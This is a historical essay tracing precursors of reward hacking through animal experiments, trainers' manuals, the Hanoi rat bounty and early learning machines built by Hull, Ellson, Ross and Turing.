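Unlike a chip, which has value because it brings food, morphine can become a reward without being exchanged for anything, and chimpanzees made dependent on it will choose it over food. *Morphine addiction in chimpanzees* (1940), by the psychologist S. D. S. Spragg, describes an experiment that began with harmless injections of salt water. Four unrestrained animals were trained to approach an investigator and accept the needle, with fruit, praise and patting as rewards. Spragg considered this preparation important because injecting chimpanzees by force would have had many undesirable effects on the experiment.

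Once the animals were dependent on morphine, he let them choose between an injection and fruit. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* (Banks and Negus, 2012) identifies this as the first published test of drug choice and reports that the result depended largely on withdrawal, the distress that follows when a dependent animal goes without the drug. Chimpanzees in withdrawal were more likely to choose morphine over fruit, the reward that had first taught them to accept injections.

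The choice gave clearer evidence than a count of how hard an animal worked for the drug would have. Banks and Negus explain why, using later experiments in which animals gave themselves drugs by pressing a lever. The number of injections typically rises with the dose, then falls at high doses. A large dose can make an animal clumsy or slow, which can lower the count even if the animal finds that dose more rewarding. Animals that can choose between a larger and a smaller dose nearly always take the larger, so a count of injections is a poor proxy for how much an animal values the drug.

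In the first stage of Spragg's experiment, the chimpanzees earned their rewards by doing what was wanted. The fruit and patting were meant to make them accept an injection, and they did. The second stage tested whether an ape would seek the drug. An ape that reached for the syringe gave Spragg an answer and broke no rule, and a refusal would have been equally informative.

The experiment illustrates the gap that Thorndike described in 1911 between what satisfies an animal and what is good for it, since the chimpanzees chose a drug over food. Their behavior also resembles that of the litter robot that tips out its bin to have something to pick up. Each injection relieved distress that earlier injections had caused, and maintained the dependence that would bring the distress back. But the experimenter started the chimpanzees' cycle, while the robot starts its own.

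### Sweetness without nourishment

Withdrawal at least gives an animal a bodily need that the drug relieves. Such relief was central to the theory of learning held by Clark Hull and his followers, who thought that food strengthens an act because it reduces hunger. Saccharin offered a way to test this, because it tastes sweet but passes through the body unchanged and provides no energy. If rewards work by relieving a need, a hungry rat should not keep working for saccharin.

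In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that saccharin served as a reward for hungry rats. The theory could still account for this if sweetness had become rewarding because it accompanied nourishment in past meals. A reward learned this way should weaken once food no longer follows it, as the sound of the empty food magazine did for Skinner's rats. Sheffield and Roby concluded that the sweet taste was rewarding in itself, because their hungry rats kept responding to saccharin.

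That conclusion did not settle how strong the reward was. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2012) tested taste and nutrition separately. Taste alone made animals prefer something and consume more of it. But without nutrition it was a much weaker reinforcer, and responding did not increase over time as it did with sucrose (table sugar). This is a reason not to treat sweetness as a complete substitute for food. Taste still had some effect, though, so the result does not restore the claim that a reward must relieve a need.

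Sheffield and Roby wanted to know whether a taste could reward an animal without feeding it. Their rats did what the experiment required and received the saccharin the experimenters meant to give them. The experimenters had not offered saccharin to get the rats to nourish themselves, so the rats did not defeat their purpose by earning it. The same was true in 1954, when rats pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain.

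The case comes closer to reward hacking if we ignore what the experimenter wanted and treat sweetness as a proxy for nourishment. Sweetness and nourishment go together in most of what a wild rat eats, so a liking for sweet things tends to lead it to energy. Saccharin is sweet but provides no energy. An experiment that Elliot Valenstein published in 1967 shows how harmful this can be. Well-fed rats preferred a 3 per cent glucose solution, which contains energy, to a 0.25 per cent saccharin solution. When he restricted their food for 30 days, they preferred the saccharin.

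If the saccharin tasted sweeter, switching to it raised the proxy while lowering the rats' energy intake, which is the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' inequality. Valenstein cautioned that this surprising preference does not always appear, but noted that when it does, a rat may starve even though it could have avoided starving. However, someone had put the saccharin bottle in the cage, so the rats had not gone looking for a flaw in their own sense of taste.

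## What did animal trainers know about animals exploiting rewards?

In 1885, thirteen years before Thorndike published his experiments on cats, a London weekly printed a story about an animal that made trouble to earn a reward for ending it.

### The Newfoundland dog

In *A Ruse Dog*, a letter to the weekly The Spectator, Clara French of Oxford wrote that some children were playing at the end of a pier on Lake Ontario when one of them stepped backwards into the water. A Newfoundland dog ran down the pier and pulled the boy out as he was sinking for the third time. Some of the other children took the dog to a confectioner's and fed it as many cakes and sweets as it would eat. The next afternoon the dog came back to the pier, but the children only stroked and patted it. It crept up behind the child nearest the edge, pushed the child in, jumped in after it and brought it to shore.

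French had not seen any of this herself but had heard the story a few months earlier. She set it near Kingston, New York, which is on the Hudson River; the Kingston on Lake Ontario is in Canada. Her letter was one of a series from readers about clever animals. Key (2011), in *Dog Stories from The Spectator*, describes others about dogs that went shopping, buried frogs and made 800-mile round trips by rail on their own. A New Zealand editor who reprinted French's letter that June, in the Taranaki Herald's *Another Dog Story*, noticed that she had not said what the dog got for the second rescue. Even if her account was true, the trick may not have worked.

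In the 1908 versions, the dog lives in Paris and is rewarded with beefsteak. The New York Times ran the story on page 14 on 2 February, according to Boing Boing's *the hilarious story of 1908 fake rescue dog* (2023). GreaterGood's *From Famous To Infamous* quotes the reporter calling it "a good story" that was "going the rounds". In Now I Know's *Hungry Hungry Hero Dog?*, the dog lives beside the Seine and leaps over a hedge to reach the first child.

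By May the story had reached another New Zealand paper, the Colonist, and changed again. In its *News Items* column, the dog is on probation with the Paris police under their prefect, Louis Lépine, who has posted it to the river bank. It rescues a child, and the grateful father gives it a large steak. Two days later it rescues another. Soon it is saving at least one child a day, and the police are looking for a maniac who throws children into the Seine. They discover that the dog has been knocking the children in, and dismiss it in disgrace.

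Lépine did have police dogs. *New York's Dog Police*, a newspaper article from the same spring, reports that he had increased their number to four hundred after a year's trial. A joke about a police dog was therefore topical, which may explain why an old story was given a new setting. None of the Paris versions names a child, a parent or an officer. Felton (2022), in *The Dog Who Kept Pushing Kids Into A River*, advises readers to be sceptical of the story, but also says it was on the front page when it was on page 14.

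The dog needs more intelligence in the 1885 version than in the later ones. It had eaten cakes once, after pulling a child out of the water. Under the law of effect, that meal should have made it readier to jump in after a drowning child. It had never pushed anyone in, so no reward could have strengthened pushing. It would have had to reason back from the cakes to the rescue, and from the rescue to a child in the water. French thought it had done so.

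The Paris dog could have learned the trick without reasoning. A large dog running about among children on a river bank might knock one in by accident, pull the child out and get a steak. The steak would strengthen the dog's tendency to knock children in as well as to rescue them. The delay before the steak is a problem for this explanation, because even a two-second wait weakened the effect of a reward on Skinner's rats, and a father would need much longer to fetch a steak.

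These stories are very weak evidence about dogs, but better evidence about what readers understood. The parents in the story want their children safe, but they reward rescues. Each time the dog pushes a child in and pulls it out, it adds to the number of rescues without doing the parents any good. The litter robot does the same when it tips out its bin. To find the story funny in 1885 or 1908, readers had to see that a reward for solving a problem can also reward causing it.

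But the people who told this story blamed the dog, and did not suggest that the parents should have been more careful about rewarding it with steak. French offered the story as proof that dogs, like human beings, can develop intelligence "at the expense of the moral nature". The Colonist's version ends with the dog's dismissal.

### Trainers' manuals

People who trained animals themselves had better opportunities to see a reward go wrong. Burroughs (1869), in *Haney's Art of Training Animals*, wrote that all professional trainers gave an animal a titbit for a successful trick and withheld it if the animal failed or did the trick badly. He considered withholding the titbit much more effective than a beating. It also gives the trainer some protection against an animal that cuts its trick short, because an incomplete trick earns no food.

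*Wheedling a Lion*, an undated newspaper item, describes a looser practice in which trainers reward practically every animal except the lion each time it does what they want "or makes an effort to". Rewarding effort can encourage token movements like those Thorndike's cats made when he let them out for licking themselves, but the item doesn't mention this problem.

Burroughs told one story of an animal that got food through a procedure meant for people. In a strict monastery, the monks dined alone. Each fetched his meal by knocking at the door of the buttery, or food store, and the cook opened it and pushed a portion out. A dog that had watched them knocked too, waited until the cook had put out the meal and shut the door, and ran off with the food. It did this a number of times. The dog succeeded because the cook used a knock as a proxy for a hungry monk.

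This story would be a good early example of an animal exploiting a proxy if it were better supported, but Burroughs gave no date, place or witness. He told it to show that animals can reason about cause and effect. In the same chapter, he made the same point with old greyhounds that cut across a hare's path instead of following every turn as young dogs do. Their shortcut is not a fault, at least if the owner just wants the hare.

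Lemmon came closer to complaining about rewards in *Training the Dog* (1914), a manual for pet owners. He wrote that many dogs will lie down, jump over a stick or sit up when told if they are hungry and confident of a titbit, but he did not consider such dogs trained. They obeyed only for "personal gain", and he thought an owner would probably lose control of a dog that had lost its appetite or saw no prospect of food. He told readers never to offer food for obedience and to use a pat and a few words of praise instead.

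Burroughs and Lemmon disagreed about food partly because their readers wanted different things. Burroughs's showman needs a dog to sit up on stage, where he can always have titbits in his pocket, so a dog that performs only for food is good enough for him. The same dog would fail the owner Lemmon writes for, who wants it to come back when it has run off after a passing carriage and there is no food in sight. Training with titbits has given that owner a dog that sits nicely in the kitchen but cannot be called off a chase.

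The trouble may have been that the dog could see when obedience would bring a reward, and not the use of food itself, as Lemmon assumed. Praise could fail in the same way if the dog learned to tell when its owner was in the mood to give it. Skinner's later work offered a different remedy, which was to make rewards unpredictable. His wartime pigeons, rewarded this way, kept pecking when no grain came.

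Lemmon also knew that a dog could learn a narrower rule than its owner intended. When a puppy made a mess indoors, he advised taking it outside at once, all the way to the ground. An owner who let go of it on the porch or the steps might teach it that "cleanly habits are required only when actually inside the house". The owner wants the porch kept clean too, but a puppy punished only for messes indoors can avoid every punishment and still foul the porch.

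Lemmon noticed something similar about punishment for running away. In a comic sketch, he described an untrained dog that chases a carriage up the street while the family shouts its name. The dog comes home after their anger has cooled, because it is "a knowing dog" and dislikes punishment, so it enjoys the chase and avoids the punishment. Lemmon invented the scene, but he called the picture "tiresomely common".

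In a 1951 magazine article, *How to Teach Animals*, Skinner explained more exactly how a trainer can go wrong with food. According to *Function matters*, it was the first publication for a general audience to recommend training with a clicker. Skinner told readers to begin by clicking and then tossing a hungry dog a piece of food, over and over, until the click itself became a reward. He warned that the dog would probably start to beg at this stage, by staring at the trainer or jumping up. The trainer should then never click or give food while the dog was close by or facing them, he advised, but wait until it turned away.

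If food keeps arriving while a dog begs, the dog will beg more, which will interfere with the next lesson. The dog is not cheating, since the trainer has not yet asked it to do anything. Skinner advised giving the food after a different behavior, without scolding the dog or treating the begging as a sign of its character.

Trainers in this literature rarely give first-hand reports of an animal cheating them. In their chapters on general principles, Burroughs and Lemmon discuss animals that perform badly or only for food, and Lemmon also mentions a puppy that might learn the wrong boundary. Those chapters don't describe a trained animal that had found an unexpected way to earn its treat.

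### The Brelands' animals

Keller Breland, who had worked with Skinner on the pigeon-guided bomb, and his wife Marian were better placed than most trainers to notice animals exploiting rewards. They knew Skinner's theory, and from the spring of 1947 they ran a business that used it to train animals in large numbers. Their first client was General Mills, which used the animals to advertise farm feed at fairs and shops.

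Breland and Breland (1951), in *A Field of Applied Animal Psychology*, described their results confidently. Their first performers were two-year-old hens. One played a five-note tune on a small piano, another tap-danced in costume, and a third "laid" as many wooden eggs as the audience called for, up to eight. The Brelands sent sets of these acts around the United States with handlers who had trained for a day or two. They reported thousands of performances "without a single failure", apart from some sluggishness when a bird was ill or overfed. They said the equipment had given them more trouble than the behaviour.

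They also wrote that they could now turn out "200 'Clever Hanses' instead of one". The comparison was unfortunate, because the original Hans had learned to respond to his questioners' unintentional cues rather than to do arithmetic.

Ten years later, Breland and Breland published their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). By then they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They had repeatedly seen an animal learn a task for food, do it well, and then begin to do something else.

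In one case, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for a shop display. It easily learned to pick up a coin. When it had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. The Brelands then required two coins for each piece of food. The raccoon spent seconds, and sometimes minutes, rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse although it earned nothing, and the Brelands gave up the display.

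In a similar task, pigs had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a bank, usually four or five for one reward. At first a pig ran back and forth eagerly. After some weeks or months it would drop a coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands wondered whether the pig was not hungry enough, but making it hungrier did not help. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

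One possible reason this problem does not appear in the 1951 report is that some of the animals left the show before their behaviour had time to deteriorate. The most successful pig act of those years, "Priscilla the Fastidious Pig", included picking up dirty clothes and putting them in a hamper, which is much like carrying coins to a bank. The Brelands had to replace Priscilla every three to five months because pigs soon grew too big to ship.

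The dancing chicken turned out better. The Brelands had planned an act in which a chicken stood on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half the birds they tried began to scratch at the platform while waiting, so the Brelands changed the act. In the new version, the bird pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched round and round for 15 seconds, until a feeder gave it food. Audiences thought the bird had turned on a jukebox and was dancing. Once on the disc, the bird only had to stand there until the feeder's timer ran out. One chicken might make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in about three hours of performing.

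The Brelands noted that a follower of Skinner could call this superstition, because food always followed the scratching. That explanation is weaker for their other chickens. In one act, a hen had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide to a customer. About a fifth of the birds began to drag capsules back into the cage and pound them on the floor, which earned no food. Some did this with more than half their capsules. In another act, hens pulled a loop to swing a bat, and got food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, hens that knew the act well jumped onto the field and chased the ball. The hens had never been able to reach the ball before, so no reward could have strengthened the chasing.

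The Brelands concluded that the animals were falling back on the movements their species use to get food, a process they called "instinctive drift". Chickens scratch the ground and break open seed pods, pigs root, and raccoons rub their prey, which can take the shell off a crayfish. Timberlake and Lucas later saw shared foraging movements in their pigeons, which fits with the Brelands' explanation.

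Nearly all of these failures are the reverse of reward hacking. Suppose a pig gets food for every fourth coin it delivers. At four coins a minute it earns 60 rewards an hour, but if it takes ten minutes to deliver four coins, it earns only six. The proxy (food) and the true value (the trainers' act) both fall, and the pig works harder for less. Thorndike's cats, by contrast, earned their reward with token licks.

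The chicken on the disc did not hack its reward, because it stood on the platform for the required time, as the Brelands had planned. It also scratched, which lost it no food. The Brelands sold the scratching as a dance, so any benefit from the difference between what the timer measured and what the bird did went to them.

The Brelands called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They blamed three assumptions: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that species differences hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any signal about equally well. They warned that reward has less power over an animal than psychologists had believed. Reward hacking is the opposite problem, because the reward controls behaviour very effectively but the trainer has rewarded the wrong thing.

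The Brelands' baseball hen cared about more than the reward, or she would have left the ball alone. Time's *I.Q. Zoo*, a first-hand account of their business, nevertheless took the popular view that "the only thing that matters to her is the reward".

### The child who learns to be annoying

Skinner's best example of a reward with unwanted results involved a mother and child. In *How to Teach Animals*, after explaining how to train a dog and a pigeon, he turned to children who seem to enjoy annoying their parents. A mother's attention is a powerful reward, but a busy mother may ignore quiet requests and answer only when the child raises its voice. The child then calls more loudly in general. The mother gets used to the new volume and again answers only the louder calls.

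Suppose, for illustration, that the child's calls vary between 55 and 65 decibels, and the mother answers only those above 60. The child learns to call at between 60 and 70. Once she is used to that, she answers only calls above 65, and the child gets louder again. Skinner pointed out that he had taught a dog to hold its head high the same way, by rewarding it for raising its head above a line on the wall and then choosing a higher line. The mother was shaping her child's voice as a trainer would, but without meaning to. The same could happen with tone, because an unpleasant voice is harder to ignore.

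Skinner wrote that the mother behaves as if someone had given her "the assignment of teaching the child to be annoying". He recommended that she answer most requests made in an acceptable voice and never reward the annoying ones.

This is closer to reward hacking than anything the Brelands reported. The child gets more of the mother's attention by doing what she least wants, because of the rule she applies. The pocket-money example at the start had the same structure. The main difference is that the mother in Skinner's example does not offer her attention as a reward for anything, so the child has not defeated a purpose she had in offering it. She has not noticed that her attention rewards the behavior.

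Unlike Clara French, Skinner blamed the reward instead of the learner. He wrote that people are almost always reinforcing one another's behaviour, "whether we mean to be or not", and that the method is as easy to misuse as to use. His warning covers parents and anyone else who deals with people. He did not mention machines in it, and he wrote it a year after the period this report covers.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

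In the same article, Skinner compared some schedules of reinforcement to daily wages and piece-work pay. Unlike pigeons, workers can be told the rule and can think about how to get round it. The French authorities in Hanoi found people doing this in 1902, when they began to pay for dead rats.

The historian Michael Vann told the story to Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The French had built modern sewers under their part of the city, and brown rats had moved in. Some climbed the pipes and came out of toilets in French homes. Scientists had recently worked out that rat fleas carry plague, which was spreading from southern China, so officials wanted the rats killed. Sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike. The city then offered the public a few cents for each rat, and accepted a tail at the police station as proof. (Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives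 the price as one cent.)

Vann found about a hundred daily forms in a colonial archive in France, covering April to July 1902. The earliest forms recorded a few hundred dead rats a day. The daily count soon reached the thousands and was often between 7,000 and 14,000. The highest, according to Saigoneer, was 20,112 on 21 June. Anyone who judged the campaign by these forms would have thought it a great success.

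After three months the authorities learned that residents were breeding rats. The residents cut off the tails, collected the bounty and released the rats to produce more. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the region around Hanoi.

Suppose a man catches ten rats. If he kills them, he earns ten bounties and the city has ten fewer rats. If he instead cuts off their tails and releases them as five breeding pairs, and each pair has eight young that he treats the same way, he earns 50 bounties and the city has 50 live rats. The number of tails, which officials use as a proxy for rats killed, goes up while the rat problem gets worse. Paying for whole rats would have stopped people from releasing the ones they had cut, but it would not have stopped the farms or the smugglers, because a dead rat from a farm looks the same as one from a sewer.

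It is uncertain how much of the total was fraudulent. The forms contain only numbers, with no explanation of why they rose or eventually fell to zero, and the surviving records are incomplete. Vann spent more than twenty years piecing the events together from archives in France and Vietnam. But he did find that the officials themselves uncovered the farming and smuggling. This is a much better case than the Newfoundland dog because people made money from the gap between a reward and its purpose, and those paying the reward discovered it.

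The French concluded that they did better by isolating the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing the bodies of the dead, all of which angered residents. They had learned only that this bounty did not work, not a general principle about rewards. Vann published an article on the rats in 2003, but he did not learn that economists called what he had described "perverse incentives" until the producers of Freakonomics telephoned him in 2012.

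## Did anyone apply these ideas to machines before 1950?

Yes. The psychologist J. M. Stephens designed a machine around the law of effect in 1929. Douglas Ellson, also a psychologist, described a device in 1935 that learned by trial and error, and in 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing trained a machine, on paper, with signals for pleasure and pain. (Skinner's pigeon-guided bomb does not count, because only the birds in it learned.)

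Other machines of the period learned something, but not from reward. A machine learns from reward, as Thorndike's cats did, if it can respond in more than one way and the result of a response changes how readily it makes that response again. A machine can instead link one stimulus to another, imitating the learning of Pavlov's dogs, which got their food whatever they did. It can also record a route and replay it.

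### Water, mercury and switches

In 1913 the engineer S. Bent Russell published the design of the earliest of these machines, which ran on water. It appeared in the Journal of Animal Behavior, which had both Thorndike and Watson on its editorial board. Cordeschi (2000), in *Early-connectionism machines*, writes that Russell was deeply influenced by Spencer, Thorndike and the psychologist Max Meyer, and hoped to simulate some "essential elements" of the way nervous connections change. Cordeschi says the machines of Russell and Stephens were meant to imitate inhibition, association and the formation of habits. Russell's debt to Thorndike does not show that his machine learned from reward, because a connection can also grow easier through use alone, as in Thorndike's law of exercise.

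Stephens drew on these ideas more plainly. He published *A Mechanical Explanation of the Law of Effect* in 1929, and planned an electromechanical machine that would embody the law. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, quotes his reasons. Stephens tested psychologists' neural theories of learning by asking whether anyone could build what they described, and was surprised to find that some offered "startling possibilities of mechanical synthesis". He limited himself to explanations of animal learning that could work in a machine. Under that rule, a physical event has to play the role of satisfaction, rather than a feeling.

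Clark Hull was the most ambitious of the builders. According to Beach (1959), in *Clark Leonard Hull*, he chose psychology partly because it would let him design and work with automatic apparatus, and he later built a machine that did nearly all the arithmetic for statistical correlations. In 1929 Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced an electrical model of Pavlov's conditioned reflex. Its main parts were U-shaped tubes of mercury and toluene, a liquid that expands when warm and pushes the mercury up until it closes a switch. In simplified form, the circuit worked like this:

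1. One button stands for food and a lamp stands for saliva. Pressing the food button always lights the lamp.
2. A second button stands for a bell. At first it does not light the lamp, but holding it down for a couple of seconds warms the first tube, and the mercury closes a switch there.
3. If someone now presses the food button, the lamp lights and current also passes through the closed switch to warm the second tube.
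4. The mercury in the second tube rises until it touches a wire from the bell button. From then on, the bell button lights the lamp by itself, until the tube cools.

The order of the buttons matters, since the food button cannot warm the second tube unless the bell button has already warmed the first. But the lamp has no effect on the rest of the circuit, so nothing that follows a response can strengthen it. Hull built his next model with the electrical engineer Robert Krueger in 1931, replacing the tubes with storage cells. The cells charged as the machine learned, ran down during extinction and afterwards partly recovered. This model imitated Pavlov's findings better, but it still linked one stimulus with another.

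Hull regarded these circuits as components. He and Baernstein wrote in *Science* that if such devices could be built, people could combine them into systems that would show "true trial and error learning". They saw no reason why learning should require living tissue any more than flight does. Hull had already noted privately in 1927 that a learning machine would need some device to vary its reactions, because a machine that always responded the same way would never produce a better response.

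Two Yale researchers, George Bennett and Lewis Ward, came a little closer in 1933 with a circuit that had two lamps, only one of which could be lit at a time. Once conditioned, it could select one of two conflicting responses. But the operator conditioned it by turning on switches that stood for stimuli, not by rewarding the right lamp. Meanwhile, the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky had designed on paper a machine of nine Baernstein-type units that would respond to only one pattern of sound. He thought a larger machine might even learn a language, at "extraordinary expense and work".

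### Ellson's pendulum

Ellson's 1935 machine learned from the results of its responses. It had three electromagnets, X, Y and Z, around a soft-iron pendulum that hung from a spring. An automatic device could strengthen or weaken each magnet by changing the number of turns of wire in use. Ellson made Z the goal and made it the weakest magnet at first, as if the correct act were the one an animal was least inclined to try.

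Cordeschi reprints Ellson's record of a run. The figures fit a simple procedure:

1. Switch on all three magnets. The pendulum swings to the strongest.
2. If it touches X or Y, that magnet loses 30 units of strength. Go back to step 1.
3. If it touches Z, Z gains 10 units and the cycle ends.
4. Before the next cycle, X and Y each regain two-thirds of what they lost in the last one.

The last rule imitates spontaneous recovery, the partial return of an extinguished response after a rest. X starts the first cycle at 100, Y at 70 and Z at 30. The pendulum goes to X twice. The first visit lowers X to 70, level with Y, and the second lowers it to 40. Y is now the strongest at 70, so the pendulum goes there and Y drops to 40. One more visit to each leaves both at 10, so the pendulum swings to Z, which is still at 30.

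| Cycle | Strength of X, Y and Z at the start | Order of the pendulum's swings | Failures before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 70, 30 | X, X, Y, X, Y, Z | 5 |
| 2 | 70, 50, 40 | X, Y, X, Z | 3 |
| 3 | 50, 40, 50 | X, Z | 1 |
| 4 | 40, 40, 60 | Z | 0 |

Ellson's pendulum always goes to the strongest magnet, so without the loss of 30 units for failure it would have swung to X forever, and Z would never have had a success to strengthen it. Thorndike's imaginary cat, in the earlier worked example, depended less on failure. It picked its acts at random, so it would sooner or later have clawed the loop even if failure changed nothing.

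Hull had published a table in 1930 that predicted how an organism obeying his principles would learn to choose among three acts. Ellson's machine made the same choices in the same order in all four cycles. Cordeschi suggests that this may be the first detailed match between intelligent performance in an organism and in an artificial model. But Hull's organism was hypothetical, so the match shows only that his assumptions were definite enough to build into a machine and that they produced learning, not that any rat learns this way.

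### The mechanical rat

The best-known learning machine of the 1930s was less like an animal. Thomas Ross, an engineer, first built a maze-learning machine, which *Scientific American* described in 1933. A photograph in Cyberneticzoo's *1933* shows its feeler in the slots of a comb-shaped maze. Ross then worked with Stevenson Smith, a psychologist at the University of Washington, on a machine that moved through a maze by itself. *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze*, which collects press reports from 1935, describes a three-wheeled device about a foot long on a 40-foot wooden track across a recitation room.

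The track had twelve forks, each with one branch that led to a dead end. On its first run, the "rat" turned right at every fork. When it hit a bumper at a dead end, it reversed past the fork, went forward again and took the left branch. On its second run it made no mistakes. Smith told reporters that no living creature could be relied on to do that after one practice.

The machine's memory was a rotating disc with twelve tabs, one for each fork in the maze. Each tab's position, up or down, recorded which way to turn. The disc rotated once over the course of the maze, so on the second run each tab came round as the machine reached the corresponding fork.

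The second run was less impressive than it sounded because, in Cordeschi's description, the dead end was on the right at all twelve forks. A machine with a single switch, which the first bump set permanently to the left, would have made one mistake on the first run and none on the second. Ross and Smith's machine made twelve on the first run because what happened at one fork did not affect what it did at the next. The disc could have stored a mixture of left and right turns, but this maze did not test that.

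A bump changed what the machine did next time, which is a little like punishment, and Cordeschi allows that it learned by a weak form of feedback akin to the law of effect. But a single bump fixed the machine's choice at a fork, and reaching the end of the maze changed nothing in it. The machine recorded a path and had no habits that grew stronger or weaker. A cart that Hugh Bradner built in a psychology laboratory in Ohio, described in Cyberneticzoo's *1937*, may have been different. It learned by trial and error, but the short entry does not explain how.

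When newspapers asked Smith what the rat was good for, he said he hardly knew, but thought it might teach students, and perhaps psychologists, something about learning. Ross had a clearer answer. He argued that one should make a mechanism in order to understand it, and that a working machine proves that a machine can do that kind of thing. This answered critics such as William McDougall, a psychologist who held that no machine could change its behaviour on the basis of memory. Ross warned that a working machine does not prove that the brain does it the same way, since very different mechanisms can produce the same result.

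### Hull's "psychic" machine

Hull expected much more than lamps and carts. In a 1930 paper on knowledge and purpose, he set out to explain how an organism could act on events that had not yet happened. Suppose an animal has often heard a rustle, then seen a shadow and then been hurt, and has responded to each in turn. Every response produces sensations inside the body that can become the signal for the next response. With practice, the rustle sets off the whole chain before the shadow appears. Some of the responses now serve only to trigger later ones. Hull called these "pure stimulus acts" and considered them the beginnings of thought. In his view, the animal carries a kind of replica of the sequence of events and can run through it faster than the events happen. It can also drop the middle steps and flee at the first sound.

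Hull saw no reason why this had to happen in a living organism. He wrote that a "psychic" machine with ample provision for pure stimulus acts could attain "a degree of freedom, spontaneity, and power to dominate ..." that neither most people nor the designers of ordinary rigid machines could conceive of. In 1931, he and Krueger added that progress towards such devices might be comparatively rapid if industry kept demanding more automatic machinery. In his private notebooks, Hull compared the coming change to the arrival of steam and electricity.

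Hull meant the phrase about dominating the environment as praise, though it reads like a warning today. He was contrasting an organism that anticipates events with a "passive reactor" that waits for them, and Cordeschi cautions against reading more into his language than this mechanism of anticipation. Hull worried about sneers from "conservative and unimaginative individuals" and planned to surround himself with a few sympathetic people as protection, but he did not suggest that a psychic machine might use its freedom against its maker.

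Hull never built it. Around the mid-1930s he gave up his plans for such machines, for reasons not given in his published notebooks, and turned to expressing his theory in equations. His own machines never did more than simple conditioning.

### Turing's unorganised machines

In 1948 Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a set of four linked electrical units. When a unit's needle strayed too far from the centre, a switch kept changing the unit's wiring at random until the needle settled. The return to balance had an effect similar to a reward, though no trainer gave one. It ended the search and left the successful wiring in place.

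That summer Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had been designing a computer. It was first printed in 1968. Copeland and Proudfoot find that other pioneers of the field seem not to have heard of it (*On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, 1996). Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganised machine", largely random in its connections, which training then organises. He also described several artificial machines of this sort.

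In one of Turing's designs, the B-type, many simple units send each other signals of 0 or 1 through randomly placed connections. A small memory attached to each connection keeps it working or disables it. Someone trains the network by setting these memories from outside, one by one, without giving it any reward. Turing had no general procedure for choosing the settings.

Turing's P-type machine learns from reward. He reasoned that a child's training depends largely on rewards and punishments, so it ought to be possible to organise a machine through just two inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. The teacher would signal pain when the machine behaved wrongly and pleasure when it behaved particularly well.

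A P-type machine is always in one of a number of states. In each state it performs a fixed action, then looks up an entry, 0 or 1, which determines the state it goes to next. At the start many of the entries are blank. Turing's rules for filling them are short:

- On reaching a blank entry, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random, writes it in as tentative and acts on it.
- A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry permanent.
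- A pain signal cancels every tentative entry, so that it is blank again.

### A short run by hand

Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified machine with five states. Doubling the present state's number, adding 1 if the entry is 1, and taking the remainder after division by 5 gives the next state (a remainder of 0 means state 5). They don't specify the actions, but action A could, for example, flash a lamp and action B leave it dark.

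| State | Action | Entry at the start | Next state if the entry is 0 | Next state if the entry is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flash | Blank | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Dark | 0, permanent | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Dark | 1, tentative | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Flash | Blank | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Dark | 1, permanent | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the teacher wants a flash on every third step, and the machine starts in state 2.

| Step | State | Lamp | What happens to the entries | Next state |
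|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Dark | The permanent 0 applies | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Flash | The entry is blank; the machine picks 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Flash | Two flashes in a row, so the teacher signals pain. The tentative entries for states 3 and 4 go blank. The machine picks 0 for state 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Dark | The entry is blank; the machine picks 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Dark | The permanent 0 applies | 4 |
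| 6 | 4 | Flash | The pattern is right, so the teacher signals pleasure. The entries for states 3 and 4 become permanent | 3 |

From here the machine cycles through states 3, 2 and 4 forever, with the lamp dark, dark and bright in turn. The lesson has worked, but it took some luck, because the two random picks after the pain signal had only a one-in-four chance of both being right.

The machine assigns credit by treating every tentative entry as equally responsible for whatever has just happened, no matter how long ago the entry was made or whether it was used. The pain at step 3 therefore wiped the entry for state 3, which had played no part in the mistake and was the one the teacher needed.

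Mistimed pleasure does more damage. If the teacher had liked the first flash and signalled pleasure at step 2, the tentative 1 for state 4 would have become permanent. State 4 would then have led back to itself, and the lamp would have flashed at every later step. The teacher could not have undone this, because under these rules pain cancels only what is tentative.

### How Turing trained his machine

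Turing's own machine was much larger. It also had inputs that served as senses, some internal memory and a tape it could write on. He ran it as what he called a paper machine, by following the rules with pencil and paper. He succeeded in turning it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation it has instructions for.

He did this in stages, rather than by rewarding good results and waiting. He first ran the machine for a long time under continuous pain, so that no tentative entry could last, while he varied the input to its senses. After watching its visible actions for thousands of steps, he could tell which state it was in. He then worked out which permanent entries would make it a universal machine. He let it wander from state to state only at the end, giving it pleasure for each right choice and pain for each wrong one.

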